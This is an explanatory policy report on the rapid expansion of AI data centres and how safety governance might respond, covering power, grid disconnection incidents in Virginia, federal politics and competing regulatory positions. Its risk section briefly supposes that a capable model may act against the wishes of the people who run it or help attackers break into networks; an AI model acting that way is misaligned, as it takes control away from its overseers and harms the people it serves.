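# How Safety Governance Should Change as AI Infrastructure Expands

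## What is being built, and what safety governance covers

AI infrastructure is the physical equipment that artificial intelligence runs on: specialised chips, the data centres that house them, and the networks, cooling and power supply that keep them working. It supplies compute, the computing power that companies use to build and run AI systems. Safety governance consists of the laws, regulators, company policies and outside checks intended to keep AI and its infrastructure from causing serious harm.

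Companies are expanding AI infrastructure very fast, especially in the United States, and people in government, industry and research disagree about whether safety governance should change in response. The question is difficult partly because the expansion causes very different problems. One company's building programme may lead to both air pollution from a gas turbine in Tennessee and a model that can break into computer networks, but separate authorities deal with these problems under separate laws.

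### How an AI data centre works

AI companies use data centres mainly for training and inference. Training builds a model by adjusting it over a vast quantity of data, and inference runs the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Both are measured in FLOPs, which are arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky estimates that a recent training run for a leading model took around 10²⁶ operations and that a typical response takes around 10¹⁴, so one training run takes about as much arithmetic as a trillion responses. At OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, the training run that produced a model accounted for less than a quarter of the company's spending on compute for research and development.

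The computation runs on AI chips, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs). One chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry through satellite images, permits and company filings. Chips that share a calculation must keep exchanging results, so operators pack them tightly to shorten the links and speed up the exchange. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Network links join the racks into one machine. Fibre-optic cable can join whole sites in the same way, though each added link is another possible point of failure during a training run.

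A data center's distance from its users adds little delay. A signal from Texas reaches New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, while a model may need ten seconds to write a thousand words. Companies can therefore build wherever they find land and electricity, which in the United States often means places with plentiful natural gas and light permitting requirements.

Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, and fans alone cannot remove it from racks this dense. Operators pump a liquid coolant through metal plates on the chips, and the coolant passes its heat to water, which carries it outdoors. A cooling tower can then shed the heat by evaporating some of the water. The alternative, an air-cooled chiller, blows air over refrigerator coils, which saves water but tends to need more power.

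Because of these overheads, two correct figures for the size of one site can differ. Epoch AI's *Methodology* separates IT power, which is what the computing hardware needs, from total facility power, which adds cooling and other losses. For each kilowatt of chips, Epoch AI typically allows 1.74 kilowatts of IT power, to cover processors, memory and networking as well. To get total facility power, it multiplies that by 1.2 for a hyperscaler (a company that owns and rents out computing on the largest scale) or by 1.4 for anyone else. One kilowatt of chips therefore needs between 2.1 and 2.4 kilowatts of site capacity. This roughly fits the figure in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, where GPUs account for about 40% of a site's power.

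Data centers normally draw electricity from the grid through a substation and keep diesel generators for backup. Plans for one site that serves the AI developer Anthropic include 238 of these generators. US air-pollution law in effect limits diesel to short emergencies, so companies that cannot wait for a grid connection install gas turbines on site. OpenAI's campus at Abilene, Texas, is planned to start on its own gas power and connect to the grid as it grows. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that the largest proposals are for campuses of several gigawatts that would build and run their own off-grid power supply.

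### Who does what along the chain

The chain starts with very few manufacturers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest features onto silicon. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all the leading AI chips and combines them with fast memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Nvidia designs chips that TSMC manufactures, and Epoch AI estimates that these made up over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use by late 2025. Google, Amazon and AMD also send designs to TSMC, while China's Huawei relies on a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restrict its access to TSMC.

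Data-centre owners buy and install the chips. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Smaller owners include CoreWeave in the United States and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Utilities and grid operators supply the power, unless the owner generates its own.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are the best-known users of these sites. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent the sites they use, while Google and Meta mostly own theirs, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Their customers range from people who chat with a free assistant to firms that build products on a developer's model. The five largest sites in late November 2026 show how often owner and user differ. The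 power figures come from Epoch AI's site database, and the owners and users come from its list of record-setting data centres.

| Site | IT power (MW) | Owner | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 676 | Meta | Meta |
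| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |

Companies' roles at a data centre can also change after it opens. Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, built Colossus 1 in Memphis and trained its Grok 4 model there. In 2026 it agreed to rent the whole site to Anthropic, a competitor. Outsiders cannot always track these changes because the rental terms for individual data centres are often secret.

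A rule that applied only to frontier developers would miss much of the world's compute. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world total at the end of 2025. Likely users of the rest include smaller developers, companies that run freely downloadable models, and social media companies that run recommendation systems. The five developers' share may rise quickly, because Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole.

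Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs and production records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. Elsewhere, a company from one country often builds or owns the hardware that a company from another country uses. The British firm Nscale owns computing hardware in Sines, Portugal, that Microsoft uses, and G42 is building a site in the Emirates for OpenAI.

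### How fast it is growing

The broadest measure is the combined computing power of all the AI chips that the main designers sell in a quarter. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that this was doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. The figure measures new capacity, not the total installed. Growth was faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold a year. Epoch AI also sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

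Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them into equivalents of one Nvidia model, the H100, based on the peak number of 8-bit operations each can perform. In Epoch AI's example, one million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s. Peak arithmetic is an imperfect measure of useful work because inference also depends on memory and on links between chips. When Epoch AI took those into account, it found that capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had grown 4.6 times in a year, while plain computing capacity had grown 2.6 times.

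Since mid-2024, the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months and the record computing capacity every seven, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. More efficient chips account for most of the gap. Doubling every ten months multiplies power capacity by 2.3 a year, and leading chips do about 40% more work per watt each year. Together these would multiply computing capacity by 3.2 a year, very close to the 3.3 implied by a seven-month doubling. The ten-month figure is relevant to electricity planning, and the seven-month figure to estimating how large a training run a single site could support.

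The individual estimates behind these trends are rough. Epoch AI expects its IT power figure for a site to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*), and its database covers only about 46% of the world's AI compute. Even so, the buildout is clearly large. Worldwide AI power capacity reached about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State, and Microsoft plans a campus in Wisconsin with 2.3 gigawatts of IT power by 2028.

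Capital spending is the other common measure. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card for the AI boom* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion in 2026 and Microsoft about $170 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives guidance of $195–205 billion for Google's parent, Alphabet, and $135–145 billion for Meta. Together, the four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion, up from a little over $640 billion in their January plans. Alphabet and Amazon have both told investors to expect a marked increase in 2027. The money no longer comes only from current business. Alphabet's third-quarter capital spending was 121% of its operating cash flow, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026).

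The four-company total is not a measure of AI spending. Amazon's share includes warehouses and delivery, and its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter. The total also leaves out Oracle, SpaceXAI and many smaller builders. Meta holds a 20% stake in two sites in Louisiana and Texas, worth an expected $41 billion, which it will lease, and the total may leave out most of their cost. By a narrower official measure, investment within the United States in data centres, computing hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US economic output in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share.

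Spending on AI infrastructure buys assets with very different lifespans. Alphabet assigns servers and network equipment a useful life of six years, and data centres seven to forty. Half of the leading chip designs are no longer used for frontier training within about four years of release. A decision about where to put a campus and how to power it will therefore outlast several generations of the models that run there.

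### Three kinds of risk

Some of the danger comes from what models can do. A capable model may help an attacker break into computer systems, or may act against the wishes of the people who run it. These risks exist wherever the model runs and have little to do with the data centre where it was trained. In October 2026 Epoch AI compared the hacking abilities of models that anyone can download with those of closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. The best downloadable model, GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, matched the leading closed models of six or seven months earlier. Once a developer publishes such a model, anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and regulating the original data centre will not undo the release.

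Facilities cause more familiar kinds of harm, mostly to the areas around them. In Memphis, xAI powered Colossus 1 with gas turbines that reportedly lacked pollution controls. According to Ostrovsky, University of Tennessee researchers later found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, had spiked in nearby neighbourhoods. Large sites can also strain the local grid, particularly if they disconnect suddenly during a disturbance. These local effects are not visible in national or global totals. AI uses only a few percent of US electricity, and data centres produce less than 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions.

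Safety governance also covers physical security. Thousands of workers from several firms pass through a large construction site, and nobody can vet them all with confidence. The cooling equipment is easy to spot from orbit, so an owner cannot hide the site from an adversary. This visibility also makes the industry easier to monitor.

Cross-domain risks begin in one field and cause harm in another. For example, the firms that make memory for AI chips also supply phones, cars and game consoles, and AI demand drove up prices in all of those markets in 2025. AI's effect on electricity prices is more contested. In the first quarter of 2026, wholesale power in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states cost 76% more than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Some industry observers instead blame the regional grid operator's faulty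 forecasts, and note that prices rose much less in Texas, which has many data centres but relies less on forecasts. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from a US technology think tank, similarly argues that where utilities pay generators based on forecast demand, households can face higher bills before any data centre is built.

If that account is right, the harm comes from the combination of new demand and an old market rule, and a regulator who looks at only one of the two will misjudge it. The World Economic Forum's *Greening intelligence* describes this as a functional mismatch, in which separate bodies deal with AI infrastructure, the environment and finance. It adds a spatial mismatch between local, national and international authorities, and a mismatch in time between quick deployment and slow-moving environmental and social needs. The article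 is about sustainability, but these categories also apply to other risks that span several fields.

### Regulatory and organisational governance

Regulatory governance consists of rules that a public body makes and can enforce. A data-centre owner in the United States typically needs air, water and building permits from local authorities. The federal government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose models to document the models' energy use. Some governments also impose duties when training a model takes more than a set amount of compute. Public bodies can also use softer tools, such as Singapore's efficiency grants and green certificate for data centres.

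Companies set up organisational governance themselves. It includes a developer's frontier safety policy (its published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them), the powers of its board, its security staff, and the outside evaluators it lets in. A company can adopt these measures in weeks and fit them to its own technology, but it can drop them just as fast unless a law or contract prevents it. The two forms of governance overlap where a law requires a company to write and follow a safety policy.

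Air permits and safety policies also apply to different companies. A permit binds whoever runs the generators, while a safety policy binds the developer, which is often only a tenant. At Colossus 1, xAI installed the turbines and trained Grok 4, and Anthropic now rents the computers, so complaints about the air and about a model could concern different companies at the same site. Speed also matters, since xAI brought the site into operation in 122 days and, as Epoch AI notes, may have set up turbines before it had permits for them.

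### Five positions and four questions

Proposals for what to do about all this fall into five broad positions:

- Existing law and companies' own responsibility are enough, and lawmakers should mend particular faults where they find them.
- The regulators who already oversee fields such as electricity should extend their rules to data centres.
- Frontier developers should carry duties that rise with the compute they use and with the dangerous abilities their models show.
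- Governments should use chips and data centres as the place to monitor, permit or restrict AI development.
- Governments should slow the expansion until safety governance has caught up.

People disagree on four questions. The first is whether more computing power means more risk. If it does not, there is much less reason for duties that rise with compute, controls on chips or a slower build-out. The second is whether legislators and regulators can make rules as fast as companies build data centres. The third is who is responsible for risks that cross domains, and in particular whether existing regulators can handle them between themselves. The fourth is whether companies' own safety governance can keep up with their growth. The case for leaving matters to companies depends largely on whether it can.

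## The case that existing law and company responsibility are enough

Supporters of this view accept that AI and its data centres can do harm. They argue that existing law covers most of it, that companies understand the rest better than legislators do, and that rushed new rules would do more harm than they prevent. The US president and the Speaker of the House of Representatives both hold some version of this view, so it comes close to describing current federal policy.

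### The view in Washington

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and more oversight. House Speaker Mike Johnson answered on television the next day that the companies "have a corporate responsibility to make sure your products are safe", as Phifer (2026) reported in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*. Johnson argued that AI companies disagree among themselves about what the guardrails should be, know more about the technology than Congress does, and can halt their own work at any time.

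In a second interview that day, Johnson did not rule out legislation, saying that "some guardrails" were necessary and that the House would return from recess to vote "if we had a solution". Two weeks later, on the day AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments at the White House, Johnson stated a plainer preference, saying "I hope it's voluntary" (Stan, 2026). Afterwards Johnson told reporters that consensus in Congress had been "elusive" and that much of what its working groups wrote in 2024 was already obsolete, according to the transcript in Turton's *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026).

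David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, is more suspicious of the companies' motives. In September he called the alarm about AI a political ploy by major players and told the leading developers to slow down on their own if they thought it necessary (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). At the end of November Amodei proposed a law that would require audits and let the government block training. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would burden startups with costs that only large companies can afford (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

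President Trump stated the broadest opposition at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November. He said AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management, but "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House pool reports, has the same wording. But Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) quotes him as saying "globalist" instead of "robust", which would limit his opposition to international rules. The administration's practice is more selective than either version suggests. Days earlier, it had moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips in other countries.

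The Trump administration has tried to make it easier to build data centres in the United States. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. It covers AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and the lines, pipelines and generators that serve them. The order directs agencies to find types of project that can skip a full environmental review and to offer federal land. It also directs the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to change its air, water and waste regulations where this would speed up permits. The order has limited reach because states and counties issue many of the permits. Virginia, for example, has removed future large data centres from its fast-track process.

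The November 2026 elections may have weakened support in Congress for relying on existing law and company responsibility. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) writes for the libertarian Cato Institute that members of the new Congress want to regulate AI, but that any bill must survive a presidential veto. Londono hopes the result will be a light-touch law.

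### AI as a normal technology

Johnson and Sacks say who should act, but they say less about why there is time for a measured response. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make that case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades and stayed under human control. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, developing useful products, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Methods may improve very fast, but most of the effects on society come only as quickly as people adopt the technology. Factory owners, for instance, gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their factories around them, which took decades.

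AI adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the vendor's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators of medicine, aviation or finance can demand evidence before a product reaches the public.

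Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that governments should aim for resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, instead of trying to confine powerful models to a few trusted companies. A model that writes an email often has too little information to detect whether the sender means to cheat the recipient, while mail filters and browsers have more. Confinement would also concentrate power and create single points of failure. Competition can tempt firms to neglect safety, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect this problem to differ by industry and want each sector's regulator to handle it. The British government's 2023 white paper on AI similarly asked existing regulators to apply shared principles in their own fields.

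Narayanan and Kapoor want more from government than Johnson does. They support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in public agencies. In November 2025 they also published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expect much faster change. Both groups agreed that transparency and auditing are worthwhile in any case, and that AI would stop being a normal technology if systems able to match people at nearly everything arrived soon. The argument for patience therefore depends on the forecast that such systems won't arrive soon.

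One weakness is that a model can have large effects before any customer adopts it. VandeHei and Allen report that unreleased Anthropic models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, so nobody's data is in immediate danger. But slow adoption offered no protection, because the discovery took place inside the developer. Cryptographers then set up an emergency group to review such incidents, a response closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

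### Scale and harm

The think tank ITIF argues that regulators should ignore scale. In its view, electricity use becomes a policy problem only when it leads to a "concrete failure", such as higher household bills, a less reliable grid or environmental damage. A cap on consumption would penalise a data centre that caused none of these. Total consumption also doesn't show whether operators are getting more work from each unit of power, so ITIF wants federal agencies to develop measures of energy per unit of useful computing. It cites an International Energy Agency projection that data centres will account for less than a tenth of the growth in world electricity demand between 2024 and 2030, but it also says that grid problems tend to be local.

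Its most persuasive example is household electricity bills, which can rise on forecasts alone. ITIF cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that higher forecast-based payments to generators in PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, would add $25–30 to the average household's monthly bill in 2025–26, compared with 2024. Data centres were also multiplying in Texas, but SemiAnalysis expected no similar jump there. The Texas operator, ERCOT, pays generators only for the electricity they deliver. ITIF acknowledges that Texas prices can spike when power is scarce.

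ITIF concludes that market design, not data centres, drives the higher bills. The comparison shows only that new demand need not raise bills under some market rules. PJM's forecasts rose partly because companies planned to build data centres, so changing either the demand or the rules could limit the rise in bills.

ITIF's comparison for water is less helpful. It puts the yearly water footprint of Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI site in Tennessee, at 346 million gallons, or about as much as two and a half busy hamburger restaurants. The restaurant figure includes the water needed to raise the cattle, which may live far from the restaurant, so the comparison doesn't show whether a town's own supply can support a data centre. ITIF more usefully recommends that the EPA identify regions short of water and encourage cooling methods that withdraw less of it there.

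ITIF does call for new rules on grid reliability. The chips in an AI data centre work in step, so they all draw full power together and then pause together. In data from Google, one workload swung between about 1 and 15 megawatts. ITIF calls this a valid concern because repeated swings can wear out transformers and disturb voltage. It wants an industry code of practice for smoothing demand. It also wants Congress to have the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity transmission, offer favourable connection terms only to sites that follow the code.

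Even people who oppose rules based on scale find it a convenient trigger. Trump's permitting order and the Ratepayer Protection Act both apply above 100 megawatts. A House committee approved the Act by 52 votes to none, and Johnson's leadership team scheduled it for a vote. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, explains that it would require state regulators to consider charging large data centres the full cost of the grid equipment built for them, including any left unused if a company cancels its plans. Regulators would have two years to decide and could say no, but they would have to publish their reasons. Size is a poor measure of harm, but it is a sensible way to choose which sites to examine first because legislators cannot know in advance which ones will cause trouble.

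### Rules that favour incumbents

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture rests on fixed costs. An outside audit may cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, but the large developer can spread the expense over far more customers. Sacks argues that the biggest labs, each with a single family of models, could cope with Amodei's plan, but that it would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. VandeHei and Allen give the safety advocates' answer that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and alter them. That may be a reason to include small developers, but it does not lower their compliance costs.

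In October Sacks made a more specific complaint about a draft bill said to come from Anthropic. The bill treated models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. Sacks wrote that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

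The arithmetic supports Sacks on this point. The proposed threshold is about a tenth of the computation used to train a recent leading model. Ten thousand Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, would cross it in 29 days if each did about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. As chips improve, a fixed threshold will catch more companies every year. But lawmakers can raise a threshold or combine it with a test of company size. California's 2025 law on frontier AI imposes its most extensive duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Sacks's complaint is a good reason to draft such a law carefully, and his wording does not rule out a narrow one.

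Some supporters of regulation also worry about capture. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The same worry applies to voluntary standards, since the companies that sign them usually have the most influence over their content.

### Delay and China

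Johnson's other main argument is that "China will overlap" the United States if the government starts to regulate AI development, as Murphy (2026) reported in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. The strength of this argument depends on how much a rule would delay developers. A duty to report accidents would hardly slow them down, but a compulsory pause might. Amodei's plan includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to develop the next one. China's Z.ai trailed the leading closed models by six or seven months in Epoch AI's comparison of hacking ability. If Chinese developers kept working through a 90-day halt in American progress, they could close almost half of that gap.

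That is close to a worst case. Hacking is only one ability, and American developers could keep doing other research during the wait. They also have far more computing power for catching up, since most of the world's AI compute is in the United States.

China also regulates AI. Since 2023 it has required many public chatbots and similar services to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier under these rules, so binding regulation does not by itself make a country's developers fall far behind. At the Shenzhen summit, President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The speech does not commit China to anything, but American negotiators can test whether China is willing to act on it.

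A lack of rules can also cause delay. In *We served opposing presidents, but we agree* (Regan, 2026), Michael Regan, who ran the EPA under President Biden, and Neil Chatterjee, who chaired FERC under President Trump, compare data centres with early aviation. In 1925 the United States had no national aviation policy and was falling behind Europe. The following year Congress put the Commerce Department in charge of commercial flight, and the industry grew under federal standards. Today, they write, the federal government has no framework for data centres even though the industry wants one, and some governors have responded with moratoriums of up to a year.

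The analogy is imperfect because people who live near a data centre are not its customers. Nervous passengers could refuse to fly, which gave airlines a commercial reason to welcome safety rules. But residents can press their county or state to refuse the next data centre, so builders also have something to gain from rules that the public trusts.

### Whether existing law is strong enough

Many laws already apply to AI. People can sue a company whose negligence injures them, hacking is a crime whatever software the hacker uses, and gas turbines at data centers need air permits. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, explains when lawsuits are enough. Lawsuits have an advantage over regulation when companies understand the risks better than officials do, and they save administrative costs because courts act only after someone is hurt. They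 fail when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue.

AI has all of these features except, perhaps, low legal costs. Developers do know more than Congress, as Johnson says. But a catastrophe could cost more than any developer owns, and a person with asthma who lives downwind of a power plant could hardly prove that a particular data centre caused an attack. Permits and emission limits have to provide most of the protection against pollution that spreads over many people.

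The Trump administration is loosening those limits, according to the Environmental Protection Network's *The Hidden Health Costs of AI Data Centers*, a September 2026 report. The network, a group of former EPA staff that campaigns against the changes, counts at least 30 federal actions since January 2025 that could increase health risks from pollution or shift costs onto communities. The total includes proposals, so it overstates how much has already changed. Seventeen of the actions mention AI or data centres, either in their text or in the agency's explanation. The other 13 are broader, and affect things like how data centres get power and how officials enforce the law. The EPA, however, counts more flexible air-pollution requirements for AI data centres as progress in its plans for 2027.

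Several of the actions concern enforcement, which the case for existing law depends on. The EPA has told its staff to use added restraint in some energy cases. The Justice Department filed 16 civil complaints in cases the EPA referred, which the network calls a historic low. The department is also seeking more power to end citizens' lawsuits under the Clean Air Act. If officials bring fewer cases and citizens lose the ability to bring their own, the same statute can protect far fewer people.

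The network also reports that air pollution linked to data centres could impose health costs of $11.7–20.9 billion a year by 2028. The estimate comes from a 2026 study by researchers at the University of California, Riverside, Caltech and the Rochester Institute of Technology. *The Unpaid Toll* (2024), an earlier paper by Yuelin Han, Shaolei Ren and colleagues, describes the method. The researchers estimate the pollution power plants emit to supply data centres and add the exhaust from backup generators. They put these emissions into COBRA, an EPA screening model that estimates how the pollution spreads between counties, how much illness and early death it causes, and what these cost in dollars.

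The width of the range seems to reflect uncertainty about demand. Its top is 1.79 times its bottom, and the ratio is almost exactly the same in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 2024 forecast that data centres will use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2028. Uncertainty about how pollution travels, or how deadly it is, would widen the range. The high-growth scenario includes about 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms and 1,300 premature deaths. US agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so deaths account for most of the cost.

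The study's figures exclude damage from the administration's changes, and the network says that nobody has yet calculated the combined effect of those changes. The estimated harm would therefore occur even under the older, stricter rules, which makes it a stronger objection to relying on existing law. It is also a concrete failure of the kind ITIF asks for, and it grows with electricity use. More than 90% of the estimated harm comes from the power plants that supply data centres, so stricter permits for on-site turbines and generators would protect the neighbours but remove only a small part of the national total.

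Congress could weaken existing law further. The SANDBOX Act, a Senate bill, would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the bill an unprecedented mechanism for broad deregulation in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*.

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, doubt that old statutes would be enough even if vigorously enforced. They borrow the idea of technical debt from programming, where building on hasty fixes creates more and more work later. They argue that governments run up a similar debt when they stretch laws meant for other industries to cover new technology, and that AI adds to it because it depends on markets for data, cloud computing and search that Congress never properly regulated. They want Congress to rework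 these laws and create a new expert agency, which would take the kind of agreement that Johnson says Congress has been unable to reach.

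## The case for extending existing regulators: data centres and the US power grid

Congress has not agreed to create an AI agency, but specialist regulators for electricity, aviation and finance have existed for decades. Supporters of extending their remit to AI argue that these regulators already have the expertise, and most of the legal powers, to control what AI facilities do in their fields, and need only bring those facilities under their rules. An engineer who has spent a career on power grids can learn what is unusual about a data centre much faster than a new agency could learn how a grid works.

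The US power grid is the fullest test of this argument. In 2024 grid operators found that a brief fault on one line could make data centres across an area stop drawing power at the same time. By November 2026 the responsible bodies had written standards for data centres and filed them for approval, without a new Act of Congress.

### Powers already on the books

Section 215 of the Federal Power Act requires FERC to certify an expert organisation to write mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, and in 2006 FERC chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). NERC drafts the standards, members of the industry vote on them, and FERC decides whether to approve them. Either NERC or FERC can enforce an approved standard. FERC can also order NERC to write a standard on a particular matter by a fixed date, as it explained when it used this power in *Reliability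 Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026).

The law left one practical gap, because NERC's standards bind only the organisations on its register, which did not include data centres. Large electricity users had rarely caused trouble themselves, and NERC had built its rules around the companies that generate and carry power. To reach data centres, it had to define a new kind of registered entity and then write standards for it.

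NERC had technical work to draw on when it did so. According to National Law Review, FERC relied heavily on NERC's record of the reliability problems that data centres had caused, rather than acting simply because they were getting bigger.

### Why data centres leave the grid together

A disturbance usually starts with a fault, such as a short circuit on a transmission line. Current rushes towards the fault and the voltage nearby collapses, until relays detect the problem and open circuit breakers at both ends of the line. This takes less than a tenth of a second. Many faults, such as those caused by lightning, are temporary, so the breakers automatically close again to test the line. If the fault is still there, the voltage collapses again and the breakers reopen.

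Servers and their cooling equipment are sensitive to these dips, so data centres protect them with an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which switches the equipment to stored energy almost instantly. Its batteries last long enough to cover a brief disturbance or to keep the equipment running until a backup generator starts.

How servers return to grid power after the dip depends on the equipment and its settings, according to NERC's *Incident Review*, a January 2025 report based partly on discussions with data-centre owners. A battery UPS typically returns the servers to the grid soon after the voltage recovers, but a rotary UPS, which combines a flywheel with a diesel engine, typically powers them until staff switch them back. Some data centres also move to backup power if they detect a set number of dips within a set time, typically three within one minute, and stay there until someone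 reconnects them by hand.

Counting voltage dips makes sense for one building, since a third dip may mean the grid is in serious trouble. But a line's automatic attempts to reconnect can cause three dips in well under a minute, even when the grid's protection is working correctly. The dips reach every data centre in the area at the same time, so those with similar settings disconnect from the grid together.

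A sudden fall in demand can be a problem for the grid because supply and demand have to match from moment to moment. Power stations cannot cut their output as fast as a UPS can switch. The surplus energy speeds up their generators, which pushes the frequency of the whole system above its normal 60 hertz (cycles per second). According to POWER Magazine, generators already at their minimum output cannot go any lower.

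Voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the network. Operators respond by switching off capacitor banks, which support voltage when demand is heavy. If frequency or voltage goes too high, it can damage equipment or set off further disturbances. Other data centres may then disconnect to protect themselves from the high voltage, which makes the problem worse.

### Two losses in Northern Virginia

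On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line. The breakers at each end made three attempts to restore the line, at staggered times, and caused six faults in 82 seconds. Each fault lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds and cut the voltage in the affected area to 25–40% of normal.

About 1,500 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid, all of it from data centres, although no utility equipment had disconnected them. Around 1,260 megawatts was lost at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours. NERC attributed most of the loss to the interaction between the line's reconnection attempts and the data centres' schemes for counting dips. The frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle, while the voltage reached 7% above normal.

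NERC did not consider the frequency or voltage dangerous on that occasion. It was concerned because engineers had long planned for the sudden loss of large power stations, but not for the loss of so much demand at once. A second loss of about 1,500 megawatts followed in the same area in February 2025.

On 22 July 2026 the loss was about two and a half times as large. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents PJM's review and preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility. At 7:56 that morning a conductor on another 230-kilovolt line pulled out of its metal sleeve, apparently because incorrectly tightened bolts had caused overheating. The protective equipment isolated the fault as designed, within two or three cycles (at most a twentieth of a second).

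Data centres shed 2,970 megawatts of load within 24 seconds of the first fault. By then the line had tried to reconnect several times, which fits the counting mechanism NERC had described, although the preliminary findings do not confirm that this was the cause. The loss pushed up the voltage, and about a minute later another 1,099 megawatts dropped off the grid. The net fall was about 3,800 megawatts, a little less than the two losses combined.

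That was 3.8% of demand across PJM, but more than a fifth in Dominion's zone. The grid's frequency reached 60.092 hertz. Within 30 seconds, the flow of surplus power from PJM to its neighbours rose from about 2,100 to 5,300 megawatts, so a failed connection on one Virginia line affected grids well outside the state. PJM brought its imbalance back within limits in nine minutes (NERC allows 30), and customers returned to the grid within half an hour.

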